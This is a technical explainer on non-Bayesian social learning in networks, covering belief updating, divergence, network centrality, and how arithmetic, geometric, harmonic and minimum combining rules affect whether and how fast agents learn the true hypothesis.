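# Learning the true hypothesis on social networks when agents share only part of their beliefs, and the power of influential agents

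## The model: private evidence, beliefs and a network

Social learning theory studies how a group can learn which of several hypotheses is true when each member holds only part of the evidence. Each member, or agent, makes its own noisy observations, forms a belief from them, and keeps adjusting it to its neighbours' beliefs. Economists apply the theory to people, such as consumers judging a product or citizens judging a policy. Engineers use much the same equations to design sensor networks that reach a decision without a central computer.

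This line of work goes back to the statistician Morris DeGroot's 1974 model, in which each agent starts with one opinion and repeatedly replaces it with a weighted average of its neighbours' opinions. Jadbabaie, Molavi and colleagues (2012), in *Non-Bayesian social learning*, added a steady stream of new private observations. With these observations, even two or three agents can become nearly certain, whereas DeGroot's agents can only mix the opinions they had at the start.

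### Evidence that rules out only some hypotheses

*Social Learning with Partial Information Sharing* (Bordignon, Matta and Sayed, 2020) uses the example of weather stations that must decide whether the day is sunny, cloudy, rainy or snowy. Suppose that it is raining and that there are three stations with one instrument each. Station 1 has a thermometer that can only rule out snow, which leaves sun, cloud and rain. Station 2 has a light sensor that can only rule out sun, which leaves cloud, rain and snow. Station 3 has a gauge that detects anything falling from the sky, which leaves rain and snow. No station can identify rain on its own, but rain is the only state consistent with all three readings.

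The four states of the weather are the *hypotheses*, and exactly one of them is true. At every time step, each station $k$ receives an *observation* $\xi$, which is a new reading from its instrument. The *likelihood* $L_k(\xi\mid\theta)$ is the probability (or probability density, for continuous readings) that station $k$'s model gives to the reading $\xi$ if hypothesis $\theta$ is true. Each station knows only its own likelihoods. A station's *belief* $\mu_k$ is the set of probabilities it currently assigns to the hypotheses, here four numbers that add up to one.

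An agent takes in one observation by Bayes' rule. It multiplies its belief in each hypothesis by the likelihood of the observation under that hypothesis, then rescales the products so that they add up to one:

$$\psi_k(\theta)=\frac{\mu_k(\theta)\,L_k(\xi\mid\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'}\mu_k(\theta')\,L_k(\xi\mid\theta')}$$

Station 3 starts with a belief of 0.25 in each state. Its gauge reports a fall with probability 0.9 in rain or snow and 0.1 (a false alarm) in sun or cloud. After one such report, its belief is 0.45 each for rain and snow and 0.05 each for sun and cloud. After a second, it is about 0.494 each and 0.006 each. With more such reports, the beliefs in sun and cloud approach zero, but rain and snow remain equally likely however long the gauge runs.

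The *KL divergence*, or just divergence, measures how fast the evidence accumulates. It is the average, over data that the true hypothesis $\theta_0$ generates, of the logarithm of a likelihood ratio:

$$d_k(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{L_k(\xi\mid\theta_0)}{L_k(\xi\mid\theta)}\right]$$

For station 3, the divergence of cloud from rain is $0.9\log 9-0.1\log 9\approx 1.76$ in natural-log units, so a typical reading multiplies the odds of rain against cloud by nearly six. The divergence of snow from rain is zero. Two hypotheses with zero divergence predict exactly the same data, so they are *indistinguishable* for that agent.

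A group can hope to find the truth only under *global identifiability*, which requires that for every false hypothesis, at least one agent has a positive divergence. The three stations meet this condition. If the gauge breaks, they no longer do, because neither the thermometer nor the light sensor can tell rain from cloud, and communication between the stations can't make up for that. Oukaci, Rodríguez Farrés and Cerquides (2026), in *Non-Bayesian Social Learning with Heterogeneous and Time-Varying Aggregation Rules*, liken the condition to a "division of cognitive labor", in which no agent has to answer every question as long as some agent can answer each one. They add that, because nobody knows beforehand which hypothesis is true, a designer should require that for every *pair* of hypotheses, at least one agent can tell the two apart. With the gauge working, the weather stations also meet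 this stricter condition.

### Who listens to whom

The network enters through the *combination weights*. The weight $a(l,k)$ is the share of its attention that agent $k$ gives to agent $l$, and $a(k,k)$ is the share it keeps for itself. Each agent's shares add up to one. Arranged as a matrix with speakers in rows and listeners in columns, the weights therefore add up to one down every column. (Economists often write the same matrix the other way round.) Here is a group of three:

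$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0.7&0.5&0\\0.3&0.3&0.3\\0&0.2&0.7\end{pmatrix}$$

Agent 1, in the first column, gives a weight of 0.7 to itself and 0.3 to agent 2. Agent 2 gives 0.5 to agent 1, 0.3 to itself and 0.2 to agent 3. Agent 3 gives 0.3 to agent 2 and 0.7 to itself, so it never hears from agent 1 directly.

An agent's *centrality* is its long-run weight in the group. The centralities are positive numbers $v(1), v(2), v(3)$ that add up to one and satisfy

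$$v(l)=\sum_k a(l,k)\,v(k)$$

Attention thus counts for more when it comes from an agent who is itself central. The solution is called the Perron vector of the matrix. In the example, agent 2 receives 0.3 of everybody's attention, so $v(2)=0.3$. For agent 1, $v(1)=0.7\,v(1)+0.5\times0.3$, which gives $v(1)=0.5$. For agent 3, $v(3)=0.7\,v(3)+0.2\times0.3$, which gives $v(3)=0.2$. Agents 1 and 3 each give 0.7 of their attention to themselves and 0.3 to agent 2, so agent 1 is two and a half times as central only because agent 2 gives it two and a half times as much attention.

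If the three agents only averaged their opinions, with no new data, each agent's centrality would be the weight of its starting opinion in the final consensus, as *Spectral Methods in Microeconomics* (2025) explains. Agent 1's opinion has no weight with agent 3 after one round, 0.15 after two and 0.48 after ten, approaching 0.5. *Performance Evaluation of Social Learning* (Scala, Carpentiero and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in general, the gap between the current and final weights closes geometrically, at a rate that depends on the second-largest eigenvalue of the matrix, here 0.7. It also notes that all agents are equally central if the rows of the matrix add up to one as well as the columns.

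These facts require a *strongly connected* network, which means that every agent can reach every other along directed links and at least one agent gives weight to itself. The second condition rules out cases such as two agents who each listen only to the other and so swap their opinions back and forth forever.

Many real networks are only *weakly connected*: some groups send information to others and receive none back. *Social Learning over Weakly-Connected Graphs* (Salami, Ying and Sayed, 2016) gives the example of celebrities on Twitter who have many followers but do not read their posts. A *sending group* is strongly connected within itself and receives no information from other groups. A *receiving group* gets information from a sending group, directly or through others. In such a network, agents in receiving groups have no long-run weight, and the sending groups share all the influence.

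### One round of diffusion social learning

Most of the models follow one scheme, *diffusion social learning*, which repeats two steps. First, every agent updates on its own new observation by Bayes' rule, as above, and obtains an intermediate belief $\psi_k$. Then it receives the intermediate beliefs of its neighbours and combines them with its own, using the combination weights. There are two standard ways to combine. *Arithmetic averaging* takes the weighted mean of the probabilities:

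$$\mu_k(\theta)=\sum_l a(l,k)\,\psi_l(\theta)$$

*Geometric averaging* takes the weighted mean of their logarithms and rescales, which is the same as multiplying powers:

$$\mu_k(\theta)=\frac{\prod_l \psi_l(\theta)^{a(l,k)}}{\sum_{\theta'}\prod_l \psi_l(\theta')^{a(l,k)}}$$

If two agents with equal weights hold beliefs (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5) over two hypotheses, arithmetic averaging gives (0.7, 0.3). Geometric averaging takes the geometric mean of their odds, 9 to 1 and 1 to 1, which is 3 to 1, so the result is (0.75, 0.25). An agent with a firm opinion has more influence on a geometric average than on an arithmetic one, especially when one of its beliefs is zero. With beliefs (1, 0) and (0.01, 0.99), the arithmetic average is (0.505, 0.495), but the geometric average is (1, 0), since anything multiplied by zero is zero. Kayaalp, İnan and colleagues (2022) point out in *On the Arithmetic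 and Geometric Fusion of Beliefs for Distributed Inference* that geometric averaging gives every agent a veto, because a single belief of zero rules out the hypothesis for everyone who listens to that agent. Geometric averaging therefore requires every agent to start with some positive belief in every hypothesis, while arithmetic averaging requires only one such agent per hypothesis.

With geometric averaging, one agent's near-zero belief in a hypothesis can pull the average close to zero. If one agent puts one in a million on a hypothesis and the other puts 0.9, the arithmetic average is 0.45 and the geometric average is 0.003. Kayaalp and colleagues suggest that arithmetic averaging may therefore be more robust to an agent who tries to mislead the others.

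An advantage of geometric averaging is that agents get the same result whether they apply Bayes' rule before or after they average. Suppose two agents with beliefs (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5) see the same new observation, which is four times as likely under the first hypothesis as under the second. With geometric averaging, the combined odds for the first hypothesis are 12 to 1 in either order. With arithmetic averaging, they are about 7.8 to 1 if the agents update first and 9.3 to 1 if they average first.

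Jadbabaie and colleagues used a *consensus* scheme instead of diffusion. Each agent mixes its own updated belief with its neighbours' beliefs from the previous round. The known guarantees for this scheme require every agent to give some weight to its own belief, while diffusion requires only one agent to do so.

### Why these agents are not Bayesian

The literature calls the agents *non-Bayesian* because of the second step, although the first uses Bayes' rule. Scala and colleagues' benchmark is an ideal central computer that sees all the data. It multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the joint likelihood of all the observations and chooses the most probable hypothesis, which minimizes the probability of error. The agents cannot do this because they do not see one another's data and seldom have the necessary model of how the readings at all the stations vary together.

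A fully Bayesian agent inside the network would have to infer the missing data. Molavi, Tahbaz-Salehi and Jadbabaie (2017) write in *A Theory of Non-Bayesian Social Learning* that the agent must keep the entire history of its neighbours' beliefs, work out where each piece of information came from, and extract from every new report whatever it has not already counted. Hązła, Jadbabaie and colleagues (2017) proved in *Bayesian Decision Making in Groups is Hard* that this task is NP-hard, which computer scientists take as strong evidence that no efficient method exists. When agents share only their best guesses, the task is hard even with yes-or-no private signals and after only two rounds. Approximating the correct belief is also hard, because it is hard even to tell whether that belief lies almost wholly on one hypothesis or almost wholly on the other. The proof concerns the worst case, and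 Hązła and colleagues do not argue that networks this hard are common. They also found an efficient method for networks with a transitive structure.

Non-Bayesian agents treat each neighbour's latest belief as a sufficient summary of everything that neighbour knows, an assumption that Molavi and colleagues call *imperfect recall*. They showed that, given this assumption and two mild conditions, the kind of averaging depends on which form of independence is also assumed. The rules are of the geometric kind if an agent's relative belief in two hypotheses may depend only on its neighbours' relative beliefs in those two, and of the arithmetic kind if its belief in one hypothesis may depend only on their beliefs in that hypothesis.

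Because agents forget the history, they can count the same evidence twice. Suppose agent 1 has seen evidence that favours a hypothesis 9 to 1, and agents 2 and 3 have seen nothing and copy agent 1. Agent 5 has independent evidence of the same strength against the hypothesis. Agent 4 listens equally to agents 2, 3 and 5. The evidence is balanced overall, but under geometric averaging agent 4 ends up with odds of about 2 to 1 in favour, because agent 1's observation reached it through both agent 2 and agent 3. DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003), in *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions*, called this failure to allow for repetition *persuasion bias*, and concluded that an agent's influence then depends on how well connected it is as well as on how accurate it is. A related error arises when an agent's own past opinion comes back to it through its neighbours and it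 mistakes that opinion for new support.

*Bayesian Heuristics for Group Decisions* (Rahimian and Jadbabaie, 2016) studies agents who observe something once, at the start, and then multiply their own belief by their neighbours' beliefs in every round, without weights that add up to one. Suppose one of two such agents begins with odds of 3 to 1 and the other with even odds. After one round both hold 3 to 1, which correctly summarises the evidence. After two rounds they hold 9 to 1, after three 81 to 1 and after four 6,561 to 1, so they become nearly certain because of one weak piece of evidence. Weights that add up to one prevent this, because agents who already agree then keep their beliefs unchanged. But such weights leave the agents less confident than the evidence allows. With weights of one half, both settle at about 1.7 to 1.

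### A worked problem with three hypotheses

Bordignon and colleagues test their rules on a small problem with three hypotheses, A, B and C, of which A is true. Each reading comes from a normal distribution with variance one, with mean 0 under A, 0.5 under B and 5 under C. B is therefore harder to distinguish from A than C is.

For a reading $x$, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio of A to B is $0.125-0.5x$. The average of $x$ is zero when A is true, so the divergence of B is 0.125. For C, the logarithm is $12.5-5x$ and the divergence is 12.5. In general, for normal distributions with variance one, the divergence is half the squared difference of the means. The divergence of C is a hundred times that of B, so C is much easier to reject. When A is true, about 40 per cent of readings are above 0.25 and favour B over A, while fewer than one in a hundred are above 2.5 and favour C over A. A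 typical reading puts the odds against C at about 270,000 to 1, but it takes some 40 readings to bring the odds against B to about 150 to 1.

In the simplest version every agent has all three models right. Bordignon and colleagues also use a version with ten agents, some of whose instruments cannot tell certain hypotheses apart:

| Agents | Mean expected under A | Under B | Under C | Divergence of B | Divergence of C |
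|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 12.5 |
| 4–6 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 7–10 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.125 | 0 |

Agents 1 to 3 can reject C at once but can never reject B, and the reverse holds for agents 7 to 10. Agents 4 to 6 confuse B with C, but because A is true, they could identify it alone, given enough readings. They would need other agents' help only if B or C were true. Bordignon and colleagues are therefore not quite right to describe the problem as one that no agent can solve alone. Together, the ten agents can distinguish every pair of hypotheses, so the problem is globally identifiable.

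### Agreeing, settling and being right

A group reaches *agreement* if all its agents come to hold the same belief. An agent *settles* if its belief converges to a fixed value, and it *learns the truth* if its belief in the true hypothesis tends to one with probability one. If every agent learns the truth, then the group reaches agreement and every agent settles. Small examples show that none of the other implications between these properties holds.

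Jadbabaie and colleagues describe two agents who each watch a coin. Under one hypothesis the two coins always land alike, and under the other they always land opposite. Anyone who saw both coins would know the answer after a single toss. But each coin is fair under both hypotheses, so neither agent learns anything from its own data. If they start with beliefs of 0.8 and 0.4 in the first hypothesis and each gives equal weight to its own belief and the other's, they agree on 0.6 after one round and stay there. Global identifiability fails here, even though the group's combined data would settle the question, because it depends on what each agent can tell from its own observations.

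In another of their cases, an agent whose coin reveals the truth outright gives some weight to the belief of a second agent, who has no useful data and does not listen back. If that weight is 0.2 and the second agent's belief stays at 0.5, arithmetic averaging keeps the informed agent's belief in the truth at 0.9. Both beliefs are stable, but the agents never agree. If the informed agent had ignored its neighbour, it would have learned the truth after one toss.

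More rarely, agents agree but their shared belief never settles. Suppose two agents use equal weights and geometric averaging, and watch tosses of fair coins. They consider only two hypotheses, both false, that heads comes up 40 per cent of the time or 60 per cent. The two always hold identical beliefs, but the accumulated evidence follows a random walk with no drift, so their common belief keeps swinging between near certainty of one hypothesis and near certainty of the other.

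An agent that predicts its observations well has not necessarily learned the true hypothesis either. It can forecast its next observation by averaging the likelihoods of the hypotheses, weighted by its beliefs. The two agents at 0.6 forecast heads with probability one half, which is correct. In the problem with means 0, 0.5 and 5, agents 1 to 3 will forecast the distribution of their own readings perfectly once they have discarded C, however they divide their belief between A and B.

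The worst outcome is *wrong convergence*, in which agents become certain of a false hypothesis, or certain that the true one is false. An agent in the group may be unable to tell it from success, because in both cases the beliefs agree and stop changing. Agents who share their full beliefs over a strongly connected network avoid it when the problem is globally identifiable. Agents who share their belief about only one hypothesis may not, and in the problem above the dangerous hypothesis is B, which is nearly right.

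## When a connected group learns the truth

On a strongly connected network, agents who share their full beliefs all learn the truth if the problem is globally identifiable and a few milder conditions hold. They do so even when no agent could have learned it alone. This holds for both kinds of averaging, though the two proofs have little in common and the conditions differ slightly.

For geometric averaging, Lalitha, Javidi and Sarwate (2014), in *Social Learning and Distributed Hypothesis Testing*, also found the pace. In the long run, the logarithm of the odds of the true hypothesis $\theta_0$ against a false one $\theta$ grows per round by

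$$d_{\text{ave}}(\theta)=\sum_l v(l)\,d_l(\theta)$$

All agents reject $\theta$ at the same rate, which is the average of their divergences weighted by centrality. This includes agents whose own observations carry no evidence against $\theta$.

### How geometric averaging adds up the evidence

Let $\lambda_{k,i}$ be agent $k$'s log-odds for the truth against $\theta$ after round $i$, and let $x_{k,i}$ be the evidence in its observation from that round:

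$$\lambda_{k,i}=\log\frac{\mu_{k,i}(\theta_0)}{\mu_{k,i}(\theta)},\qquad x_{k,i}=\log\frac{L_k(\xi_{k,i}\mid\theta_0)}{L_k(\xi_{k,i}\mid\theta)}$$

Bayes' rule adds $x$ to the log-odds. Geometric averaging then takes the weighted mean of the neighbours' log-odds. The rescaling drops out, because it divides both beliefs by the same number. One full round is therefore

$$\lambda_{k,i}=\sum_l a(l,k)\,\bigl[\lambda_{l,i-1}+x_{l,i}\bigr]$$

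This is a linear recursion, and applying it over and over back to the start gives

$$\lambda_{k,i}=\sum_l [A^i](l,k)\,\lambda_{l,0}+\sum_{t=1}^{i}\sum_l [A^{i-t+1}](l,k)\,x_{l,t}$$

The weight of an observation in agent $k$'s log-odds depends on how many averaging steps it has been through. After $n$ steps, an observation by agent $l$ has a weight equal to the entry of $A^n$ in row $l$ and column $k$. On a strongly connected network, this weight tends to agent $l$'s centrality $v(l)$ as $n$ grows, whichever agent $k$ is. So all but the latest few observations of agent $l$ have a weight close to $v(l)$.

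By the law of large numbers, the average of $x_{l,t}$ over many rounds tends to its expected value, the divergence $d_l(\theta)$, so $\lambda_{k,i}/i$ tends to $d_{\text{ave}}(\theta)$. Every centrality is positive, and global identifiability makes at least one of the divergences positive, so $d_{\text{ave}}(\theta)$ is positive and the log-odds grow without limit. The belief in $\theta$ is at most $e^{-\lambda}$, so it shrinks to zero. This happens for every false hypothesis, so the belief in the truth tends to one.

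The starting beliefs enter only through the first sum, which tends to a fixed number while the evidence keeps growing. The observations must be independent from one round to the next, but they may depend on one another across agents, because the law of large numbers applies to each agent's own sequence. Agents can also miss some rounds. *Fast Convergence Rates for Distributed Non-Bayesian Learning* (Nedić, Olshevsky and Uribe, 2015) uses a model in which each agent gets a new observation only with a certain probability, and its divergence is weighted by that probability, so an agent who observes in half the rounds contributes half as much as it would by observing in every round.

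### Three weather stations, none of which can decide alone

Suppose that it is raining and that the three weather stations of Bordignon and colleagues listen to one another with the weights of the three-agent matrix, which give them centralities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Suppose also that the thermometer at station 1 reports frost with probability 0.9 in snow and 0.1 otherwise, and that the light sensor at station 2 reports glare with probability 0.9 in sun and 0.1 otherwise. Each of these instruments then matches the gauge at station 3, with a divergence of 1.76 for any state that it can tell from rain.

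| False hypothesis | Stations that can reject it | Their total centrality | Growth of log-odds per round | Typical factor on the odds per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 1 | 0.5 | 0.88 | 2.4 |
| Sun | 2 and 3 | 0.5 | 0.88 | 2.4 |
| Cloud | 3 | 0.2 | 0.35 | 1.4 |

The stations reject cloud last because only station 3, the least central, has evidence against it. Station 1 also rejects cloud, although it never hears station 3 directly. A reading from station 3's gauge has no weight at station 1 in the round in which it arrives, then weights of 0.06, 0.10 and 0.13 in the next three rounds, rising toward 0.2. At station 3, the weight starts at 0.7 and falls to 0.2.

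These early differences leave a permanent gap. If all beliefs start out equal, the odds against cloud typically reach 1,000 to 1 after about 12 rounds at station 3, 20 at station 2 and 23 at station 1. From then on, all three stations gain at the same pace. A strong starting opinion also delays learning but doesn't prevent it. If station 1 began with odds of a million to one for cloud over rain, the whole group would need about 20 more rounds, because half of station 1's initial log-odds would stay in everyone's log-odds permanently.

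### Arithmetic averaging: from good forecasts to the truth

The logarithm of an arithmetic mean does not split into a sum, so the linear recursion cannot be used. Jadbabaie and colleagues used a different argument for their consensus scheme, and Zhao and Sayed (2012) adapted that argument to diffusion in *Learning Over Social Networks via Diffusion Adaptation*. They showed that agents come to forecast their own observations correctly, and then that agents who do so must have found the truth.

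Let $m_l(\xi)$ be agent $l$'s forecast, the probability it assigns to the observation $\xi$ before seeing it. When $\xi$ arrives, Bayes' rule multiplies the agent's belief in the truth by $L_l(\xi\mid\theta_0)/m_l(\xi)$. The expected logarithm of this multiplier is the divergence $D_l$ between the actual distribution of the observations and the forecast, which is zero if the two are identical and positive otherwise. So an agent's own observations raise the logarithm of its belief in the truth, on average, whenever its forecast is wrong.

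The averaging step cannot undo this gain, because the logarithm of a mean is at least the mean of the logarithms. Let $J_i$ be the centrality-weighted average, over the agents, of the expected value of $-\log\mu_{k,i}(\theta_0)$. It is zero when everyone is certain of the truth and large when the truth looks unlikely to them. Zhao and Sayed's steps give

$$J_i\;\le\;J_{i-1}-\sum_l v(l)\,\mathbb{E}[D_{l,i}]$$

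Since $J$ can't fall below zero, the forecast errors of all future rounds add up to at most $J_0$, so they must shrink towards zero. If there are four hypotheses and every agent starts with a belief of 0.25 in each, $J_0$ is $\log 4\approx 1.39$. Forecasting heads at 50 per cent for a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time gives an error of about 0.02 per round, so a group in which every agent made that error would reach the limit in about 69 rounds.

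An agent can make correct forecasts without knowing the truth, as the example of the two fair coins showed. Zhao and Sayed partly solved this problem by assuming that each agent has a *prevailing signal*, an observation that is more likely under the truth than under any hypothesis the agent can distinguish from the truth. The agent's forecast for this signal is the average of the signal's probabilities under each hypothesis, weighted by the agent's beliefs. Any belief left in a hypothesis the agent can distinguish from the truth would make this average too low, so a correct forecast means that no such belief is left.

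Many ordinary problems have no prevailing signal. *On Non-Bayesian Social Learning* (Molavi and Jadbabaie, 2011) gives the example of a coin that lands heads with probability 1/3 under the true hypothesis, 1/4 under one false hypothesis and 3/5 under another. Heads are more likely under the second false hypothesis than under the truth, and tails are more likely under the first. An agent with belief 16/21 in the first false hypothesis, 5/21 in the second and none in the truth would assign the correct probabilities to the next toss. But it would give two heads in a row a probability of 0.133, when the true probability is 0.111.

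Molavi and Jadbabaie proved that under the consensus scheme the agents' forecasts become correct for stretches of any fixed length, not just for the next observation. A long enough stretch can therefore replace the prevailing signal. In this example, heads, tails, tails works because it has probability 0.148 under the truth, compared with 0.141 and 0.096 under the two false hypotheses. In general, they use a stretch in which each outcome comes up as often as the truth predicts. The assumption of a prevailing signal can therefore be dropped, as long as the agents can collectively distinguish the truth from the false hypotheses.

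The last step is to show that a false hypothesis rejected by one agent is rejected by all. An agent's new belief in a hypothesis is a weighted average of values that can't be negative, so if the average tends to zero, each belief that went into it must too. If an agent rejects cloud for good, everyone that agent listens to must therefore reject it as well, even if their own instruments can't rule it out. The same applies to the agents they listen to, and so on through everyone in a strongly connected network. Global identifiability means that some agent can rule out each false hypothesis, so all agents are left with only the truth. Jadbabaie and colleagues illustrate the result with a ring of seven agents who all learn the truth, although each hears only one other agent and can rule out just one of seven false hypotheses.

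### Zero beliefs and impossible observations

Geometric averaging lets any agent veto a hypothesis, so the group can't learn the truth if even one agent rules it out. Suppose it is raining, but station 3 starts out certain that it isn't. Station 2 also gives rain zero probability after one round, and station 1 does after two. No later evidence can raise that probability, so the group becomes certain of cloud, which fits the readings best among the remaining states. If different agents rule out different hypotheses until none is left, the rule is undefined, because probabilities that are all zero can't be rescaled to sum to one.

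With arithmetic averaging, station 3 recovers in the first round because it takes in some of station 2's belief in rain. Fully Bayesian agents can never revise a belief of zero, so agents who average arithmetically do better here.

Matta, Bordignon and colleagues (2019), in *Interplay between Topology and Social Learning over Weak Graphs*, point out that the premise of finite divergences allows a model to give zero likelihood only to observations that never occur. If a false hypothesis breaks this rule, the group still learns the truth, but the formula for the pace no longer applies, because one observation that is impossible under the false hypothesis eliminates it at once. Learning can fail when an agent's model of the truth is slightly wrong and gives zero likelihood to an observation that can occur. For example, station 3 might believe that its gauge never misses a fall, when it misses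 one in ten. The first miss, which occurs within 22 rounds with probability 0.9, reduces the station's belief in both rain and snow to zero. Geometric averaging passes the zeros on to everyone, and the group ends up certain of cloud. Nedić and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring every hypothesis to give at least some fixed positive probability to every observation that can occur.

### Hypotheses that no agent can tell apart

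Global identifiability is necessary as well as sufficient, given the other premises. If the gauge breaks, the second sum in the formula for the log-odds of rain against cloud is zero, and the first tends to the centrality-weighted average of the starting log-odds. Suppose that station 1 began with odds of 4 to 1 for rain over cloud, station 2 with even odds, and station 3 with 9 to 1 for cloud. The stations still reject sun and snow, and they come to agree on odds of about 1.3 to 1 for rain over cloud. These odds are the same whether it is rainy or cloudy, because they depend only on the stations' influence and starting beliefs.

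More sophisticated agents would not necessarily do better. In the example of the two coins that land alike or opposite, each agent's belief never changes, so a fully Bayesian neighbour who hears only that belief learns nothing from it, even if they know exactly how the coins are linked. To learn the truth, the agents would have to share the tosses themselves.

### Agents out of reach

Lalitha and colleagues test strong connection on a problem with four hypotheses arranged in a two-by-two grid. Agent 1's observations reveal which column contains the true hypothesis, and agent 2's reveal the row. When the agents listen to each other, with agent 1 giving 0.1 of its attention to agent 2 and agent 2 giving 0.4 to agent 1, both learn the truth. They then let agent 1 listen only to itself, while agent 2 divides its attention equally between the two. Agent 1 finds the column but stays undecided between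 the two hypotheses in it. Agent 2 also fails to learn the truth, although it has its own evidence on the row and hears about the column from agent 1.

Agent 2 never settles on the truth because agent 1's log-odds between the two remaining hypotheses are stuck at zero, which halves agent 2's accumulated evidence in every round. If an observation is worth one natural-log unit on average and the data are normally distributed, agent 2's log-odds fluctuate around one and favour the false hypothesis about 11 per cent of the time, indefinitely. Unreachable agents that hold firm opinions, instead of none, can steer the others (see the later sections on influential groups).

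The other half of the definition, that at least one agent gives weight to itself, matters less. Lalitha and colleagues also ran a case with two agents who listen only to each other. Both learned the truth, though their beliefs swung more on the way. The agents swap beliefs every round, so each belief collects evidence from both. The consensus scheme is stricter on this point. Zhao and Sayed explain that an agent who gives itself no weight in that scheme discards its new observation, whereas in diffusion its neighbours still receive it.

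The network need not be connected in every round either. Nedić and colleagues let the links change between rounds and require only that, over some fixed number of rounds, the links together connect everyone. Parasnis, Franceschetti and Touri (2020), in *Non-Bayesian Social Learning on Random Digraphs with Aperiodically Varying Network Connectivity*, proved that agents on randomly changing networks can learn the truth even without this condition. When the condition holds, their agents also reach agreement when the truth is not identifiable.

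### When every hypothesis is wrong

The last premise is that one of the hypotheses describes the data correctly. Geometric averaging still leads somewhere definite without it. For any two hypotheses $\theta$ and $\theta'$, the log-odds of $\theta$ against $\theta'$ grow per round by

$$\sum_l v(l)\,\bigl[d_l(\theta')-d_l(\theta)\bigr]$$

where each divergence now measures the distance of the hypothesis from the actual distribution of agent $l$'s data. The group therefore becomes certain of the hypothesis with the smallest weighted divergence. Nedić and colleagues proved this for networks in which all agents are equally central. Rodríguez Farrés and Cerquides (2026), in *Contagious Misinterpretations*, extended it to fixed directed networks, where each agent's data count in proportion to its influence. If two hypotheses tie for the smallest value, the group rejects all the others but may never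 settle between those two. The argument for arithmetic averaging has no such extension, because it follows the belief in a true hypothesis and here there is none to follow.

In an example from Nedić and colleagues, two agents take readings from normal distributions with variance 1, agent 1's with mean 1 and agent 2's with mean 2. None of the three hypotheses has these means.

| Hypothesis | Mean expected by agent 1 | Mean expected by agent 2 | Divergence for agent 1 | Divergence for agent 2 | Sum |
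|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0 | 0.125 | 2 | 2.125 |
| Second | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| Third | 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.625 |

Agent 1 alone could never choose between the first and second hypotheses, and agent 2 alone could never choose between the second and third, but together they settle on the second. Nedić and colleagues draw the same conclusion for separate communities that each favour a different hypothesis. Once connected, the communities all come to agree on the hypothesis that best fits their combined data, and some must give up the one that best fits their own.

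The hypothesis that best fits the group's combined readings can still be false. Suppose again that hypotheses A and B have means 0 and 0.5, and that A is true but some instruments read 0.4 too high. The group settles on A if the centrality-weighted mean of all readings is below 0.25, halfway between the two means. In the three-agent network, a fault at agent 1 alone gives a weighted mean of 0.2. The group still learns the truth, but its log-odds in favor of A grow by only 0.025 per round instead of 0.125. If agent 3 also has this fault, the weighted mean rises to 0.28 and all three agents become certain of B. Agent 2, whose instrument has no fault, would have found A by itself. It could detect the mistake from a record of its readings, which average 0 where B predicts 0.5, but the learning rule uses each reading once and then discards it.

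## How the combining rule affects speed and error

A group that is certain to learn the truth may still learn it too slowly to be useful. The agents' evidence, the network and the combining rule determine how fast it learns. Under geometric averaging, the speed is the centrality-weighted average of the agents' divergences, so agents with no evidence lower the average and slow learning. Other rules can be much faster or slower on the same data and network.

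### Four ways to combine the same beliefs

Suppose two agents with equal weights hold beliefs of 0.001 and 0.5 in a false hypothesis. Arithmetic averaging gives 0.25, and geometric averaging gives 0.022 before rescaling. *Harmonic averaging* takes the reciprocal of the weighted mean of the beliefs' reciprocals, giving 0.002. The *minimum rule*, proposed by Mitra, Richards and Sundaram, takes the lowest belief, 0.001. Under this rule, each agent also keeps a separate belief based only on its own data and compares it with its neighbours' beliefs.

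The four rules rank in the same order for speed. In the earlier example of three weather stations, only station 3 (divergence 1.76, centrality 0.2) can tell cloud from rain, which is the true state.

| Rule | How fast belief in a false hypothesis falls | Rate for cloud, per round |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | More slowly than under geometric averaging | At most 0.07 |
| Geometric | At the centrality-weighted average of the divergences | 0.35 |
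| Harmonic | At least at the largest divergence, minus a charge for attention to others | At least 1.40 |
| Minimum | At the largest divergence | 1.76 |

In the long run, cutting the belief in cloud by another factor of a million takes 8 rounds under the minimum rule, at most 10 under harmonic averaging, 39 under geometric averaging and more than 200 under arithmetic averaging.

Arithmetic averaging is slow because stations 1 and 2 have no evidence against cloud and give most of their weight to themselves and each other. Even if station 3 reported a belief of zero in every round, their belief in cloud would fall by only about 6.4 per cent per round. Under harmonic averaging, station 3 gives a weight of 0.7 to its own belief, so combining can raise that belief by a factor of at most 1/0.7. This cancels at most 0.36 of the 1.76 by which its evidence lowers the natural log of the belief each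 round. The beliefs of stations 1 and 2 then fall at the same rate, because one very small belief dominates a mean of reciprocals.

### Agents with different and changing rules

These rates assume that everyone uses the same rule forever. Oukaci and colleagues let each agent have its own rule and change it over time, on a schedule fixed in advance. They proved that all agents still learn the truth with probability one under these conditions:

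- An agent's combined belief in a hypothesis rises with its own belief and with each neighbour's, and ignores everyone else's. Doubling all the inputs doubles the output, and equal inputs come out unchanged.
- An agent may lean towards its more confident neighbours or its more doubtful ones only within limits. For the family of power means, $\left(\sum_l a(l,k)\,x_l^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$, the exponent $\rho$ must lie between −1 (harmonic) and 1 (arithmetic), with geometric averaging at 0. The minimum is the limit as $\rho$ goes to minus infinity, so the theorem does not cover it.
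- The network is strongly connected and its links are fixed. Agents may pay less and less attention to others, but this attention must fade more slowly than $1/t$, where $t$ is the number of rounds.
- The problem is globally identifiable, every hypothesis gives every possible observation a positive likelihood, and all starting beliefs are positive. Observations are independent between rounds and between agents. The proof uses independence between agents only once, and Oukaci and colleagues expect that it can do without it.

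The limit on how much an agent leans on any one neighbour prevents a single misguided neighbour from dominating its belief. The limit on fading attention keeps agents from ceasing to listen too early. An agent who does so may settle on a belief before distant evidence arrives, and then also fails to relay that evidence to others.

Oukaci and colleagues also showed that any such rule is equivalent to geometric averaging with weights that shift as the beliefs change. An agent's log-odds after combining are therefore a weighted mean of the log-odds before. It follows that the highest log-odds in the group can grow in one round by no more than the strongest piece of evidence that arrives in that round. This puts a ceiling on the speed of every agent, whatever the rules:

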